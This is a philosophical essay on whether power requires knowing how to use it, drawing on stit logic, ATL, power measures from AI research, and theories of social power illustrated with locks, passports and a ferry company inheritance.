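ATL has a single symbol for what an agent can guarantee. The logic of "seeing to it that" (*stit*) breaks this into parts. It represents time as a tree whose paths are the ways things might go. An agent's action rules out some of these paths, and she *sees to it that* φ, written [stit]φ, if φ is true on all the paths that remain. If ◇ means "it is possible that", then ◇[stit]φ means that the agent could see to it that φ. This is the formula for what Duijf and colleagues call causal ability, such as your ability to pick the queen of diamonds from a face-down deck.

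It is harder to find a formula for epistemic ability, which you lack if you don't know which card is the queen. The two obvious candidates are:

- K◇[stit]φ: the agent knows that she could see to it that φ.
- ◇K[stit]φ: it is possible that the agent knowingly sees to it that φ.

In 2017 John Horty and Eric Pacuit argued that neither of these is right. They imagined that somebody puts a coin on a table and you bet on whether it is heads up or tails up. You have the epistemic ability to win only if you know which side is up. But K◇[stit]*win* is true even if you don't, because you still know that one of the two bets would win.

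The second candidate, ◇K[stit]*win*, fails because it is false in both versions. In Horty and Pacuit's models, what you know at a given moment is the same on all the paths still open at that moment, so you can't tell a future in which you are betting heads from one in which you are betting tails. Even if you know that the coin is heads up, you never know that you are making the winning bet.

To solve this, Horty and Pacuit added *action types* to the logic. Betting heads when the coin is heads up and betting heads when it is tails up are different actions of the same type. You have the epistemic ability to win if there is an available type of action that you know would win. This definition gives the right answer in both versions, and it is essentially the approach ATL researchers had already taken.

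Duijf and colleagues think the problem was the assumption that you don't know what you are doing. I find this convincing, since people usually do know which bet they are making. If you can distinguish the futures in which you bet heads from those in which you bet tails, then ◇K[stit]*win* is true when you know which side is up and false when you don't. They also prove that you can turn any model of Horty and Pacuit's kind into one without action types that gives the same answers about epistemic ability, at least when the goal doesn't involve knowledge. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) describes the logical form of epistemic ability as still under discussion. But much of the disagreement may be about notation, since Kuncová, Broersen and colleagues, in *Ability and knowledge*, found a strong correspondence between models with action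 types and another common way of representing the two kinds of ability.

Broersen, who worked on both of these projects, has remarked that we do far more things unknowingly than knowingly. Someone who sends an email may cause many things they never think about. So if we count every causal ability as a power, most of a person's powers are probably unknown to them.

### Who in the group has to know?

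A group can have a winning plan that only some of its members, or none of them, know about. Logicians distinguish three ways a group can know something. The group has *pooled* (or "distributed") knowledge of a fact if its members could work it out by combining everything they know. *Everybody knows* the fact if each member knows it individually. The fact is *common knowledge* if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end.

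Belardinelli and colleagues give an example in which two people, whom we can call Ana and Ben, want to meet. It is 3 p.m. Greenwich Mean Time. Ana can go to the meeting place now or wait an hour, and Ben can go at 3 or at 4, local time. There are three possible situations:

| Situation | Local time now | What they must do to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Paris in winter | 4 p.m. | Ana goes now and Ben goes at 4 |
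| London in winter | 3 p.m. | Ana goes now and Ben goes at 3, or Ana waits and Ben goes at 4 |
| London in summer | 4 p.m. | Ana goes now and Ben goes at 4 |

Ana can't tell Paris in winter from London in winter, and Ben can't tell London in winter from London in summer.

Suppose Ana and Ben are in London in winter. Ana knows that it is winter and Ben knows that they are in London, so if they pooled their knowledge, they could agree to meet at 3. If they can't talk, each still knows of a joint plan that would work. Ana knows that they will meet if she goes now and Ben goes at 4 if they are in Paris or at 3 if they are in London. Ben knows that they will meet if he goes at 4 and Ana waits if it is winter or goes now if it is summer. These are different plans, so if each of them follows the one they know about, Ana will go at 3 and Ben will go at 4.

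Now suppose they are in Paris in winter. Ana's plan would work here too, and this time both of them know it, because Ben can tell that they are in Paris. But Ana thinks that they might be in London, where the plan would require Ben to go at 3 and he wouldn't know whether it was winter or summer. In summer he would miss her by going at 3, so he might well go at 4 instead. So Ana can't rely on Ben to follow the plan in every situation she considers possible. Belardinelli and colleagues conclude that two people may fail to coordinate even if both know that their plan would succeed. On their strictest definition, a group can achieve something only if it is common knowledge that its plan would work, and Ana and Ben don't meet this standard in any of the three situations.

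Which kind of knowledge matters depends on whether the members can talk before they act. If they can, pooled knowledge is often enough, because a phone call would let Ana and Ben settle on a plan. If they have to act separately, it would be misleading to say they can meet just because their combined information would tell them how.

### Actions that nobody has thought of

These logics represent ignorance as uncertainty between possibilities, which is different from never having considered a possibility. In the usual models, an agent has the same actions available in all the states she can't tell apart, so she always knows what her options are. If she doesn't know something, she also knows that she doesn't know it.

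This makes it hard to describe the woman who has never thought about applying for a British passport. If we include applying among her actions, and it would work in every state she hasn't ruled out, she counts as knowing *de re* of a plan that would get her a passport. If we leave it out, she lacks even the causal ability to get one. Neither description seems right. Lorini and colleagues explicitly treat "awareness" as another word for belief, so their definition of power can't distinguish her from someone who has considered applying and wrongly thinks she isn't eligible.

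In the 1980s Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a logic with a separate symbol for awareness. An agent knows something *explicitly* only if it is true in every state she considers possible and she is aware of it. The woman might then know implicitly, but not explicitly, that applying would work.

Halpern and Leandro Rêgo later extended this idea to games. In an ordinary game, every player knows all the moves that anyone can make. Halpern and Rêgo describe both the real game and the game as each player sees it at each point, which may leave out some moves. A player chooses only among the moves she is aware of, so she may have a winning strategy in the real game that doesn't exist in the game as she sees it. They also allow for players who suspect there are moves they haven't thought of.

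This seems to describe the woman's situation better. Applying for a passport is one of her moves in the real game, but it is missing from her own version of the game until somebody mentions it to her. We still have to decide which game determines how much power she has.

### Plans that are hard to work out

The standard logics also assume that agents are perfect reasoners, who know everything that follows from what they know. Suppose the combination of a safe is the first ten digits of π, and Cyril knows this. According to these logics, he knows *de re* how to open the safe, since the digits are the same in every possible state. In reality, he might not know which digits to dial.

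Chess is a more familiar example. Both players can see the whole board and know the result of any move. If a player has a winning strategy from some position, then according to ATL she also knows *de re* that it wins, because she considers only one state possible. Under ATL, a beginner therefore has the same abilities as a grandmaster. Jamroga and colleagues describe subjective ability as being able to "identify and execute" a strategy, but that description fits only agents with unlimited time to think.

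One alternative is to model how an agent actually reasons. Moore's report summarizes work by Kurt Konolige, who represented an agent as having initial beliefs and a process for drawing conclusions from them. The process may miss some of the conclusions that follow. On this approach, Cyril would know how to open the safe only if his reasoning produced the digits.

McCarthy and Hayes had already noticed that "can" might mean several things for a computer program. First, it might mean that a subprogram exists that would achieve the goal if it were in memory and running, even if the main program has no information about it. Second, it might mean that the information in memory implies, by a proof the main program is able to check, that this subprogram would work. Third, it might mean that the main program's usual problem-solving method would find the subprogram if the main program had the goal.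 A chess program could meet the first condition but not the third if a winning line existed that its search would never reach.

Even an outside observer may struggle to tell whether an agent has a winning plan. If agents always know what state they are in, a computer can check this in time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. Jamroga and colleagues explain that the check is much harder when agents have limited information, and that no algorithm can do it in some versions of the problem. Belardinelli and colleagues describe a way to turn any computer program into a game for two players, who have a joint strategy for avoiding an error if and only if the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, so no algorithm can tell, for every such game, whether the players have a winning plan.

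## Does power include what you could find out how to do?

A healthy adult who has never studied Finnish can learn to speak it but can't speak it yet. So being able to acquire an ability is different from having it. The difference is less clear when Maisy has the combination to the safe on a piece of paper in her pocket, since we say she can open the safe even though she hasn't read the paper yet.

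Perhaps this is because the two descriptions allow different amounts of time. "She can speak Finnish" is about what would happen if she started speaking now, but "Maisy can open the safe" allows her a moment to read the paper. Outcomes have deadlines, even if unstated. If Maisy wants the safe open by noon and can find the combination by eleven, she already has power over whether it is open by noon, but the paper doesn't help if she needs the safe open within two seconds. Someone who knows no Finnish may have the power to give a speech in Finnish in five years, but not this afternoon. So an ability seems to count toward an agent's power over an outcome if she can acquire it before the deadline without needing luck.

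Rob Miles raised a version of this problem with the AI researcher Alexander Turner, who publishes online as TurnTrout, after a talk about power. Miles asked whether an agent that is shut in a box, but can think of a good plan for getting out, already has the power it would have outside. Turner replied that an agent with consistent beliefs won't expect its power to grow, because it has already counted what it expects to be able to do later. It sees itself gaining power only when something surprises it. By this reasoning, Maisy gains no power by reading a note she knew was in her pocket, but she gains a lot if she finds one there unexpectedly.

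*Epistemic cans* argues that being in a position to know something is the same as being able to know it. If that's right, asking whether Maisy is "in a position to know" the combination only restates the question, and we have to settle these cases by looking at what finding it out would involve.

### Three locks

Suppose a lock has three digits and each try takes ten seconds. Anyone who works through the 1,000 combinations in order will open it within about 2.8 hours, and on average in half that time.

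Suppose a lock has a ten-digit combination and each try takes one second. Trying all ten billion combinations would take about 317 years, so someone who dialed day and night for 60 years would have a 19 percent chance of opening it.

Finally, suppose a three-digit lock seals for good after three wrong tries. Someone who doesn't know the code has a 3 in 1,000 chance of opening it, and more time doesn't improve that chance.

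Maisy has a uniform strategy that she knows will eventually open either of the first two locks, but one would take an afternoon and the other would take centuries longer than she will live. One might instead say that power comes in degrees, and that Maisy has more of it the less time, money and risk it would take her to find out what to do.

This view doesn't require an arbitrary line. At ten seconds a try, searching every combination takes 2.8 hours for a three-digit lock, 28 hours for four digits, 12 days for five, and about three years for seven. It would be strange if Maisy had full power over the four-digit lock and none over the five-digit one. The view also fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of control, on which simple and intentional ability may be two ends of a gradient instead of two separate kinds.

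However, the degrees don't form a single scale. If Maisy has one minute, she has a better chance with the lock that seals (0.3 percent) than with the ten-digit lock (60 in ten billion). If she has 317 years, she is certain to open the ten-digit lock, but her chance with the other is still only 0.3 percent. So we can't say which lock she has more power over until we know how long she has. A defender of degrees can accept this and describe her power as a schedule of her chances of success for each amount of time, money and risk. That seems better than a single number, though it's more complicated than what most people mean when they call someone powerful.

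Mandelkern would probably say that there is a 0.3 percent chance that Maisy is able to open the lock, not that she is 0.3 percent able to open it. But someone who wants to know how safe the locked contents are will care about the 0.3 percent whichever way we describe it.

### What she would have to learn

In *The Priority of the Epistemic*, the philosophers Scott Scheall and Parker Crutchfield define a person's "epistemic burden" as everything she doesn't yet know but would have to know in order to reach a goal deliberately, including know-how as well as facts. Maisy's burden is what she would still have to learn to open the safe. Scheall and Crutchfield distinguish this from "epistemic cost", which is what she spends on learning it. The same burden can be met at different costs, depending on how she learns.

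The two three-digit locks show why the distinction is useful. Maisy's burden is three digits for both, but she can meet it in an afternoon without the seal and probably can't meet it at all with the seal. The ten-digit lock has a larger burden, which she could meet by dialing for up to 317 years or by listening for a few seconds to a colleague who knows the number. How hard it is to discover a combination therefore depends on where the information is and who will share it, so we can't infer the difficulty from the size of the burden.

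Scheall and Crutchfield say that a person "deliberately can" do something if she knows enough to do it, or can learn enough, without the help of luck. By this definition, Maisy deliberately can open the three-digit lock that doesn't seal. This seems right, and it is a reason to count some of what people could find out how to do as part of what they can do.

Scheall and Crutchfield go further in a later paper, *The misplaced, if not erroneous, nature of many obligation attributions*, where they claim that every meaning of "can" involves knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the case of the woman in the miswired elevator, who can get to the second floor although she is wrong about which button to press. The claim is also weaker than it sounds, since they count talents, capacities and abilities as kinds of knowledge. On that definition, lifting a piano requires knowledge simply because it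 requires strength.

### How people learn what they can do

Dialing numbers in order is an unusually bad way to learn, because each failure rules out only one number. If the ten-digit lock clicked whenever one of its digits was right, Maisy could find the digits one at a time, in at most 100 tries and less than two minutes. Most abilities are more like the lock that clicks. If you can almost lift a suitcase, for example, you know something about which other suitcases you could lift.

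Schwarz illustrates the process with an imagined robot. The robot can send various signals to its motors, but its designers don't tell it what each signal does. Early in its life it picks signals at random and watches what happens. If one of them raises its left arm, the robot learns that it was able to raise that arm on that occasion, which is a specific and effective ability. After this has happened in various conditions, it can infer that it has a general ability. From then on, whenever it knows that the conditions are right, it also knows that it can raise its arm and which signal to send, even if it leaves its arm where it is, so trial and error has turned an effective ability into a transparent one.

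This works only if the robot knows which signal it sent. If Maisy opened the safe by spinning the dial with her eyes shut, she would learn that she had been able to open it, but not how to open it again.

Schwarz allows for other evidence too. If lifting 20 kilograms feels easy, you can probably lift 25, and if you feel confident about one calculus problem, you can probably solve a slightly harder one. But these feelings are useful only because experience shows that they tend to be right.

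In *Abilities and the Epistemology of Ordinary Modality*, Vetter (2024) gives more weight to what acting feels like. Vetter thinks standard theories of how we know what is possible don't explain how we know our own abilities. On this account, we learn that we have an ability through repeated success together with the feeling that we are bringing it about. Success alone isn't enough, because a person may blush regularly, or even win several lotteries, without being able to do either at will. Vetter also denies that we learn about our own abilities by watching other people. This seems too strong in Maisy's case, since she lacks only information and could get it by watching a colleague dial.

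Schwarz objects that a feeling of agency doesn't tell you what you have to do to succeed again. In the seminar notes *Ability and epistemology* (2024), Mandelkern asks how Vetter's account would cover abilities we have never used. He knows, without having tried, that he could make rude noises with his mouth during a lecture. He also knows that he can't run a four-minute mile.

In a related paper, *An Agency-Based Epistemology of Modality*, Vetter points out that we need to know some of our abilities before we can act sensibly. A person who wants a drink of tea reaches for the mug. She doesn't first try stretching her lips toward it or moving it by telepathy. Without any such knowledge, our simplest actions would be "chaotic guesswork", and Vetter suggests that infants may start out that way.

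This raises a puzzle, since it seems that a child must do things on purpose to learn that she can, but must know that she can before she does them on purpose. *Knowing what you can do* (2026) answers that children get their earliest evidence of what they can do from things they do unintentionally while exploring and imitating. If so, everybody begins with abilities they don't know about and finds them by trying things. We should then expect abilities to stay unknown longest where trying is dangerous or expensive. The alarm on Dotty's three doors, for example, makes it dangerous for her to try them.

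### Measuring power by the best plan

Some researchers have tried to measure power with a formula, and they have had to decide how much the agent knows. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal as a *reward function* R, which gives each state of the world a score. A *policy* is a rule that says what to do in each state. Their measure, POWER, is

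POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over possible goals R, of [V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's current state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. V* is the total reward the agent would collect by following the best policy for the goal R. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent has no control over where she starts, and the fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as a single state's score. If the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2. An agent who can choose between two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, because the larger of two random numbers is 2/3 on average.

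To apply this to a safe, suppose each goal gives one random score to the safe being open and another to it being shut. The best policy is to dial the right number on the first try if open scores higher, and to leave the safe alone if shut does. So Maisy's POWER is 2/3, regardless of how many digits the lock has, whether it seals, or whether she knows the combination. It would fall to 1/2 only if no number opened the safe.

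The measure credits Maisy with a policy she has no way to identify. Turner and colleagues assume that agents act optimally and can see what state they are in, though they relax the optimality assumption in an appendix and hope that later work will cover environments that agents can only partly observe. Modeling the lock as a lottery, in which any number she dials has a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening it, would not avoid the problem, because it would describe a different lock whose combination is set after she dials.

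Turner later gave a more dramatic example in the TurnTrout talk, in which a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. There is probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate everyone watching, because human brains aren't secure systems. The best policy would begin with those twitches, so by this measure you are still quite powerful. Turner prefers to ask how well *your own* way of learning and choosing would achieve various goals, given what you have observed so far.

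### Measuring power by the agent's own plan

To adjust the safe calculation, suppose Maisy has an eight-hour day and what matters is whether the safe is open or shut at the end of it. If it stayed shut whatever she wanted, her average score would be 1/2. If she were certain to open it whenever she wanted to, her average would rise by 1/6, so a chance *p* of opening it adds *p*/6.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose another measure, which they designed for AI systems that would try to preserve people's power. For each goal *g* that a person might have, they estimate C(*g*), the probability that she would achieve it if she had it, with a reduction for delay. The estimate uses a model of how she would really behave, which can include her limited knowledge and imperfect reasoning. Her individual power is then

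I = log₂ (the sum of C(*g*)^ζ over all the goals)

They suggest setting ζ to 2, which favors reliable success over long shots. Someone who is sure to achieve whichever of *k* goals she picks has log₂ *k* bits of power. Maisy has two possible goals, and she can always leave the safe shut, so if we ignore delay she has log₂(1 + *p*²) bits.

| Lock | Chance of opening it in a day (*p*) | POWER | Score of Maisy's own plan | Individual power, in bits |
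|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination known | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Three digits, unlimited tries | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Ten digits, unlimited tries | 0.0003% | 0.667 | 0.5000005 | less than 0.0000000001 |
| Three digits, seals after three tries | 0.3% | 0.667 | 0.5005 | 0.000013 |

Both measures based on Maisy's own plan treat the three-digit lock as if she already knew the combination, because a day is long enough to find it. If she had only an hour, she could try 360 combinations, so she would have a 36 percent chance of finding the right one. Her score would fall to 0.56 and her individual power to 0.18 bits, but POWER would stay the same.

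The exact numbers depend on choices that aren't facts about Maisy. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) also allows ζ to be 1, in which case the measure reflects her chance of succeeding at a randomly chosen goal. That would give her 0.0043 bits over the lock that seals, more than 300 times as much as before, but the order of the locks would be the same.

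An agent's own plan is also harder to specify than the best plan. After Turner's talk, Ben Pace said he didn't know how to define which solutions a human could find. Turner suggested limiting how much the agent has observed or how long it can search, but said he had no clean answer. Daniel Filan noted that a program that has learned to play an Atari game may have no separate part that represents its goal, so it isn't obvious what it would mean to give it another goal and see how well it did.

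These measures also give the wrong result for Dotty, which is a more serious problem. Her room has a single unlocked door, but she thinks it is locked, so she would stay in her chair even if she wanted to leave. Her chance of leaving is zero, so she scores the same as somebody in a room with no door. POWER correctly distinguishes the two rooms. So a measure based on the best plan gives the right result for Dotty and the wrong one for Maisy, and a measure based on the agent's own plan does the reverse.

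### No reason to look

Suppose Maisy's predecessor wrote the combination to the safe on the underside of Maisy's desk drawer. Maisy doesn't know it's there. Reading it would take her five seconds, so it may seem that finding out the combination takes very little effort and that she can open the safe.

But five seconds is how long the luckiest search would take. We have to measure discovery by the search the agent would actually carry out. Otherwise, finding the combination of any safe would take a single try, since you could always dial the right number first. If Maisy would search her desk within an hour of deciding to open the safe, then she can open it in about an hour. If she would never look under the drawer, the writing there makes no difference to what she can deliberately do.

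The hard case is someone who wants the outcome but doesn't suspect that looking into it would help. Suppose the woman who is a British citizen through a parent would love to live in Britain. She could learn from an hour of reading that she can get a passport, but she has never thought to check.

Scheall and Crutchfield would probably say that applying isn't an option for her. They argue that before we consciously consider anything, our minds filter out courses of action that we seem too ignorant to carry out. Someone who knows nothing about cars doesn't consider repairing the engine herself. They apply the same reasoning to finding things out. In an example they take from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, a social worker has more than 150 cases, and one of the children dies. She could have opened that child's file and seen the danger, but she couldn't check every file properly and had no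 reason to pick that one. Scheall and Crutchfield conclude that she could have found out only by luck.

That seems right about the social worker, but less so about the passport. Even if someone had told the social worker that one of the children was in danger, she would still have had 150 files to get through. If someone told the woman that she could get a British passport, she would have one within weeks.

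This suggests a test between the two kinds of measure: whether the agent would succeed in time if she wanted the outcome and knew that she could bring it about, but nobody told her how. Dotty passes, because she would walk to the door and open it. The woman passes too. Maisy passes with the three-digit lock that doesn't seal, and almost certainly fails with the other two. You fail in front of the soldiers, because you would know that some twitches would work but not which ones. Much like Schwarz's proviso in the definition of transparent ability, the test assumes that the agent knows she can succeed, but not that she knows how. However, it also counts what she would find out along the way.

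The test isn't perfect, because knowing that something can be done is sometimes a large part of finding out how. A mathematician who learns that a conjecture has a short proof may search for it much longer and look in different places. It is then unclear whether the test revealed a power she already had or gave her a new one.

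## Must people and groups know of their social power to have it?

Nora lives beside a harbor and has spent years signing petitions that ask the local ferry company to stop burning dirty fuel. A great-uncle she never met has just left her 60 percent of the company's voting shares. She already owns them but doesn't know it, because the lawyer's letter went to an old address. With that majority, she could replace the whole board and get cleaner fuel by filling in a form. Does she have power over the company?

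If somebody told Nora she could make the ferries switch fuel, she would ask why, find a lawyer, and probably have a new board within months. So she would succeed if she knew she could, even if nobody told her how. In that respect she is like Dotty, who would walk out of her room if she knew she could. But Dotty's door is unlocked whatever anybody believes, while a company consists of people, who may know about Nora's shares even if she doesn't and may act on what they think she wants.

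### Owning the means

In *Toward a theory of social power*, Goldman (1972) sought a framework exact enough to test claims such as the claim that a "power elite" dominates a country. Abizadeh counts Goldman among the theorists who hold that power works through people's actions, and cites the same paper for the case of a farmer with a rainmaking machine. The machine works only on days that would otherwise be dry. Today it rains anyway, so the farmer leaves it off. Abizadeh thinks she still exercises a power to ensure that it rains, because she would have switched the machine on if the sky had stayed clear.

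Nora also owns something that would get her what she wants, but she isn't standing by to use it. If the ferry company switched to an even dirtier fuel tomorrow, she would sign another petition. A farmer who didn't know about the machine in her barn would be in the same position, and it would be odd to say that she was making sure it rained.

Morriss (2002) argues in *Power* that power is best thought of as a form of ability. If so, any ambiguity in "able" is also an ambiguity in "power". Nora has the effective ability to replace the board, but she lacks the transparent ability because she doesn't know what to do.

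Power also involves more than causing things. Abizadeh borrows Morriss's example of a man who gets robbed because a thief sees him pull out his wallet to give money to a beggar. The man helped to cause the robbery, but he didn't exercise power over the thief. Similarly, suppose the lawyer's letter does reach Nora, but she takes it for an advertisement and throws it away. If the company's rules let the annual meeting go ahead without her, the chairman will win with 25 of the remaining 40 percent. Nora will have helped him keep his job, but nobody would call this an exercise of her power.

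### What counts as trying?

The political theorist Brian Barry, whose account Lukes and Haglund discuss, divides a person's chances of getting what she wants into her "luck", the probability that she will get it without trying, and her "decisiveness", how much trying would raise that probability. The more opposition she could overcome, the more power she has.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the ferries will switch fuel if Nora does nothing. If she tries in the only way she knows, by signing another petition, the chance might rise to 11 percent. If she votes her shares, it would rise to nearly 100 percent. Her decisiveness is therefore either one percentage point or about 90, depending on what we count as trying. She could defeat all the other shareholders combined with her vote, but she can't overcome any serious opposition with her petitions. Barry's definition thus raises the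 same problem as G. E. Moore's analysis of "can", which implies that Maisy could open the safe only if she would succeed if she tried.

Dowding built on Barry's account by asking how likely you would be to get what you want, if you acted, in possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in what other people prefer. Nora is still ignorant in all those worlds, so she goes on signing petitions. Dowding may not have intended it, but his account therefore implies that she has very little power, unless "if you acted" covers anything she could do instead of what she would do.

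*Social* power in Dowding's sense has to be deliberate, and Nora could threaten to fire the chairman only after learning that she can fire him.

### Deciding without knowing it

In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert says that an agent has power over an outcome to the extent that the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. This definition covers power over things, oneself, and other people, and it allows for degrees. It also allows people to wield power unconsciously, since the choices and intentions involved need not be conscious.

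Some people do seem to have social power without knowing it. Imagine a manager who frowns whenever her staff disagree with her. She wants them to agree, though she would never admit it to herself, and they have learned to keep quiet. She gets her way by frowning, without knowing that she frowns or why.

Nora, by contrast, has no unconscious intention to vote her shares, because she has no thoughts about them at all. Whether Gilabert's definition applies to her depends on what "can voluntarily determine" means. It might mean that some voluntary act of hers would settle the matter, which is true, since she could fill in the form. Or it might mean that she can settle the matter as she chooses, which is false while she doesn't know about the form. Gilabert also describes power as agents' "ability to shape aspects of the world as they will", which sounds more like the second reading.

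### Three tests

Abizadeh gives a more specific account, on which an agent has exercised what he calls *agential* power if she passes three tests. The *welcome test* is whether she favors the outcome or, if it hasn't happened yet, whether it would come about if she favored it. The *intentional action test* is whether the outcome comes about through something she does intentionally. The *linkage test* is whether her favoring the outcome helps to explain why she acts as she does.

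Nora fails the welcome test because she already favors cleaner fuel and the ferries still burn the dirty kind. But Dotty would fail it too, since she would stay in her room even if she wanted to leave. Anyone who thinks Dotty has the power to leave should hesitate to deny that Nora has power for this reason alone.

Abizadeh's example of the Bumbling Master, inspired by the comedies of Plautus, shows how much knowledge can matter. A household god has arranged things so that Master accidentally treats his slave well whenever he tries to treat her badly, and badly whenever he tries to treat her well. Because he always gets the opposite of what he wants, he never passes the welcome test. Once he works this out, he sets out to treat her well when he wants to treat her badly, and his plans succeed. Abizadeh says that Master now exercises power, even though in one sense he doesn't intend the results.

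Only Master's beliefs have changed, and each thing he might do has the same effect as before. He was like the woman in the elevator with crossed wires, and most people would say that she *can* get to the second floor. If we speak of Master the same way, he could treat his slave badly all along, and discovering the trick only let him do it when he wanted to. But Abizadeh's test implies that he gained a power. The two descriptions seem compatible, since one is about what his actions could produce and the other is about whether he gets what he wants.

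The linkage test doesn't require people to foresee the results of their actions. Abizadeh imagines a prime minister whose circumstances are so uncertain that she can't predict the results of any of her decisions. She acts out of habit, or because procedure requires it. It would be absurd to conclude that she has no power over what follows. On Abizadeh's account, she favors acting as she does and favors her decisions having effects, even if she has no particular effects in mind. Lukes and Haglund make a similar point about investors whose decisions put strangers out of work. The investors may not know these strangers exist, but it's hard to believe that this puts the job losses beyond their power.

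The prime minister and the investors know they are in charge of something, and are ignorant only of the consequences. Nora doesn't know she is in charge. When she throws away the lawyer's letter, she has no attitude toward how her votes affect the company, because she doesn't know she has any. So the cases of the prime minister and the investors show that someone can exercise power without knowing what it does to people, but not that someone can exercise power without knowing she has it.

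### When somebody else knows

Suppose the chairman finds a copy of the will. He now knows that Nora could fire him, and he is afraid she will find out. He reads her letters to the local newspaper and quietly orders cleaner fuel, hoping she will have no reason to use the shares if she ever learns about them. If she had complained about fares instead, he would have cut fares.

Nora now gets what she wants because she wants it, although she still knows nothing. Abizadeh calls this *elicitory* power, which works without the holder's intentional actions. It only has to pass the welcome test, but it must pass in general and not just once, so what happens must vary with what the person prefers. One example is the power of the mafia godfather whose men kill a police officer he has never heard of.

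His men might behave like that for several reasons, and Abizadeh describes a godfather for each. A vengeful godfather gets his way because his men fear what he would do if they failed him. A figurehead couldn't punish anybody, but his men follow his wishes because it is an easy way to coordinate and they know that rival gangs will destroy them if he falls. An old, bedridden godfather has neither threats nor rivals to keep his men obedient, but they have served him so long that they can't imagine doing anything else. Abizadeh also describes a prophet so charismatic that her admirers satisfy her wishes before she is conscious of having them.

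Abizadeh points out that the vengeful godfather would get the same results even if he couldn't harm his men, as long as they believed he could. Suppose the chairman has confused Nora with another woman of the same name, who owns no shares but also writes to the newspaper. If he does whatever he thinks this other woman wants, Nora gets nothing despite her votes. By the same reasoning, the other woman has elicitory power over the ferries, although she has no votes and doesn't know that anybody is listening.

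A person can have elicitory power without knowing that she has it. Her power then depends on the beliefs and habits of the people around her, and it may disappear if they change their minds.

### Is it just luck?

Barry and Dowding would say that the letter-writer is lucky. Barry distinguishes people who do well by exercising power from the "passive beneficiaries of the activities of others". Lukes and Haglund use Mexico and Costa Rica as one example of his view. If Mexico's interests tend to match those of the United States more closely, Mexico will get what it wants more often, but this makes it luckier than Costa Rica, not more powerful. Dowding adds that luck can be "systematic". In his view, capitalists often get what they want without doing anything, because of how society works. To find out whether they also have power, he would look at whether they could respond if somebody challenged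 their interests.

Lukes and Haglund reply that "systematic luck" stretches the meaning of "luck" too far. Winning a lottery is luck, but if the same people keep winning, we want to know why, and calling them lucky doesn't explain it. They also think capitalists constrain politicians by carrying on with business, whether or not they intend or even notice it, because a government's chances of reelection depend on the economy.

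Abizadeh agrees that benefiting isn't enough. If your neighbor happens to splash water on your parched garden, you are just lucky. The same is true of a benefit that comes every day. Someone who likes clean water and lives where the pipes reliably provide it doesn't have power over what comes out of the tap, because if she came to prefer kombucha, she would still get water. On this view, we can tell power from luck by asking what would happen if the person wanted something else.

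This seems to answer the objection in Nora's case. If a new law forced every ferry company to use cleaner fuel, Nora would be lucky, since the law would have passed whatever she preferred. But if the chairman is trying to please her, what he does depends on what she wants, and that doesn't seem to be luck.

The answer is less convincing in another of Abizadeh's cases. The owner of a small business wants low corporate taxes, but family responsibilities prevent him from moving away. Hundreds of other owners can move, so the government keeps taxes low to stop them from leaving. His preferences have no effect on the government. Abizadeh nevertheless says that this owner has power, because his preferences change along with the other owners'. If they all came to need a better-educated workforce, they would prefer higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise taxes.

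But if only the business owner who can't move came to prefer higher taxes, nothing would happen. He gets what he wants only as long as he wants what the others want, which is also true of Mexico. If we count him as powerful, we should probably count Mexico too, provided its interests would change along with those of the United States. It seems better to ask what would happen if one person's preferences changed while everyone else's stayed the same. The godfather passes that test, as does Nora once the chairman knows about her. The business owner fails it, so Barry and Dowding may be right about him.

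### Is knowledge one resource among others?

Gilabert lists knowledge among the resources of power, alongside prestige, money, weapons and organization. If knowledge is only one such resource, then lacking it reduces a person's power without necessarily removing it, just as lacking money does, and people can make up for it in other ways.

Târziu (2025), in *The Power of Knowledge*, develops the comparison only for practical success, not for political power. Somebody with a basket of apples can make a pie, press cider or give the apples away, but she may be allergic to apples or have no oven. The basket only makes it more likely that she will do something useful. Târziu thinks knowledge works much the same way. Sylvie, who grew up in Paris, knows its shortcuts and rush hours, while Irma, a newly arrived tourist, doesn't know how to get from her hotel to the Louvre. Sylvie is likely to do better,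 but Irma might pick the right street by chance. Târziu also notes that knowing what could stop climate change leaves a person feeling powerless to stop it.

Weatherson (2024), in a book chapter that shares the title *Power* with Morriss's book, explains more precisely what knowledge adds. In the chapter's example, Lupin can type 220348 into a phone whether or not he knows that it is the passcode. If he does know, he can unlock the phone as a rational action rather than by a lucky guess.

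The comparison with other resources works well for much of what Nora doesn't know. She has no idea how to run a ferry company, but as majority owner she could use money to hire people who do. The comparison works less well for her not knowing that she owns the shares. No amount of money or prestige would make up for that, because she would have no reason to spend any of it on the company, and doubling her holding wouldn't help either. Without this knowledge, she can't use her other resources on purpose. Gilabert's list of questions to ask about any power has a separate place for "enabling conditions", without which an agent can't use the resources she has, and knowledge of ownership seems to belong there.

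Even so, knowing about the shares is an enabling condition only for using them deliberately. Nora could still get her way because the chairman fears her, and she could still vote the shares by accident, perhaps by signing a form she took for another petition. Whether she "has power" before she learns of the shares depends partly on how hard it would be for her to find out. One phone call from the lawyer would be enough, which is a good reason to say that she already has the power. That would be much harder to say if the only copy of the will had burned and nobody alive knew about it, even if the shares still legally belonged to her.

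### Overlooking power that you use

Nora's power is unused as well as unknown, but people also overlook power that they use every day. The sociologist Charles Kurzman and five colleagues call this "powerblindness" and argue that positions of power can produce their own kind of blindness (Kurzman, Ghoshal et al., *Powerblindness*, 2014).

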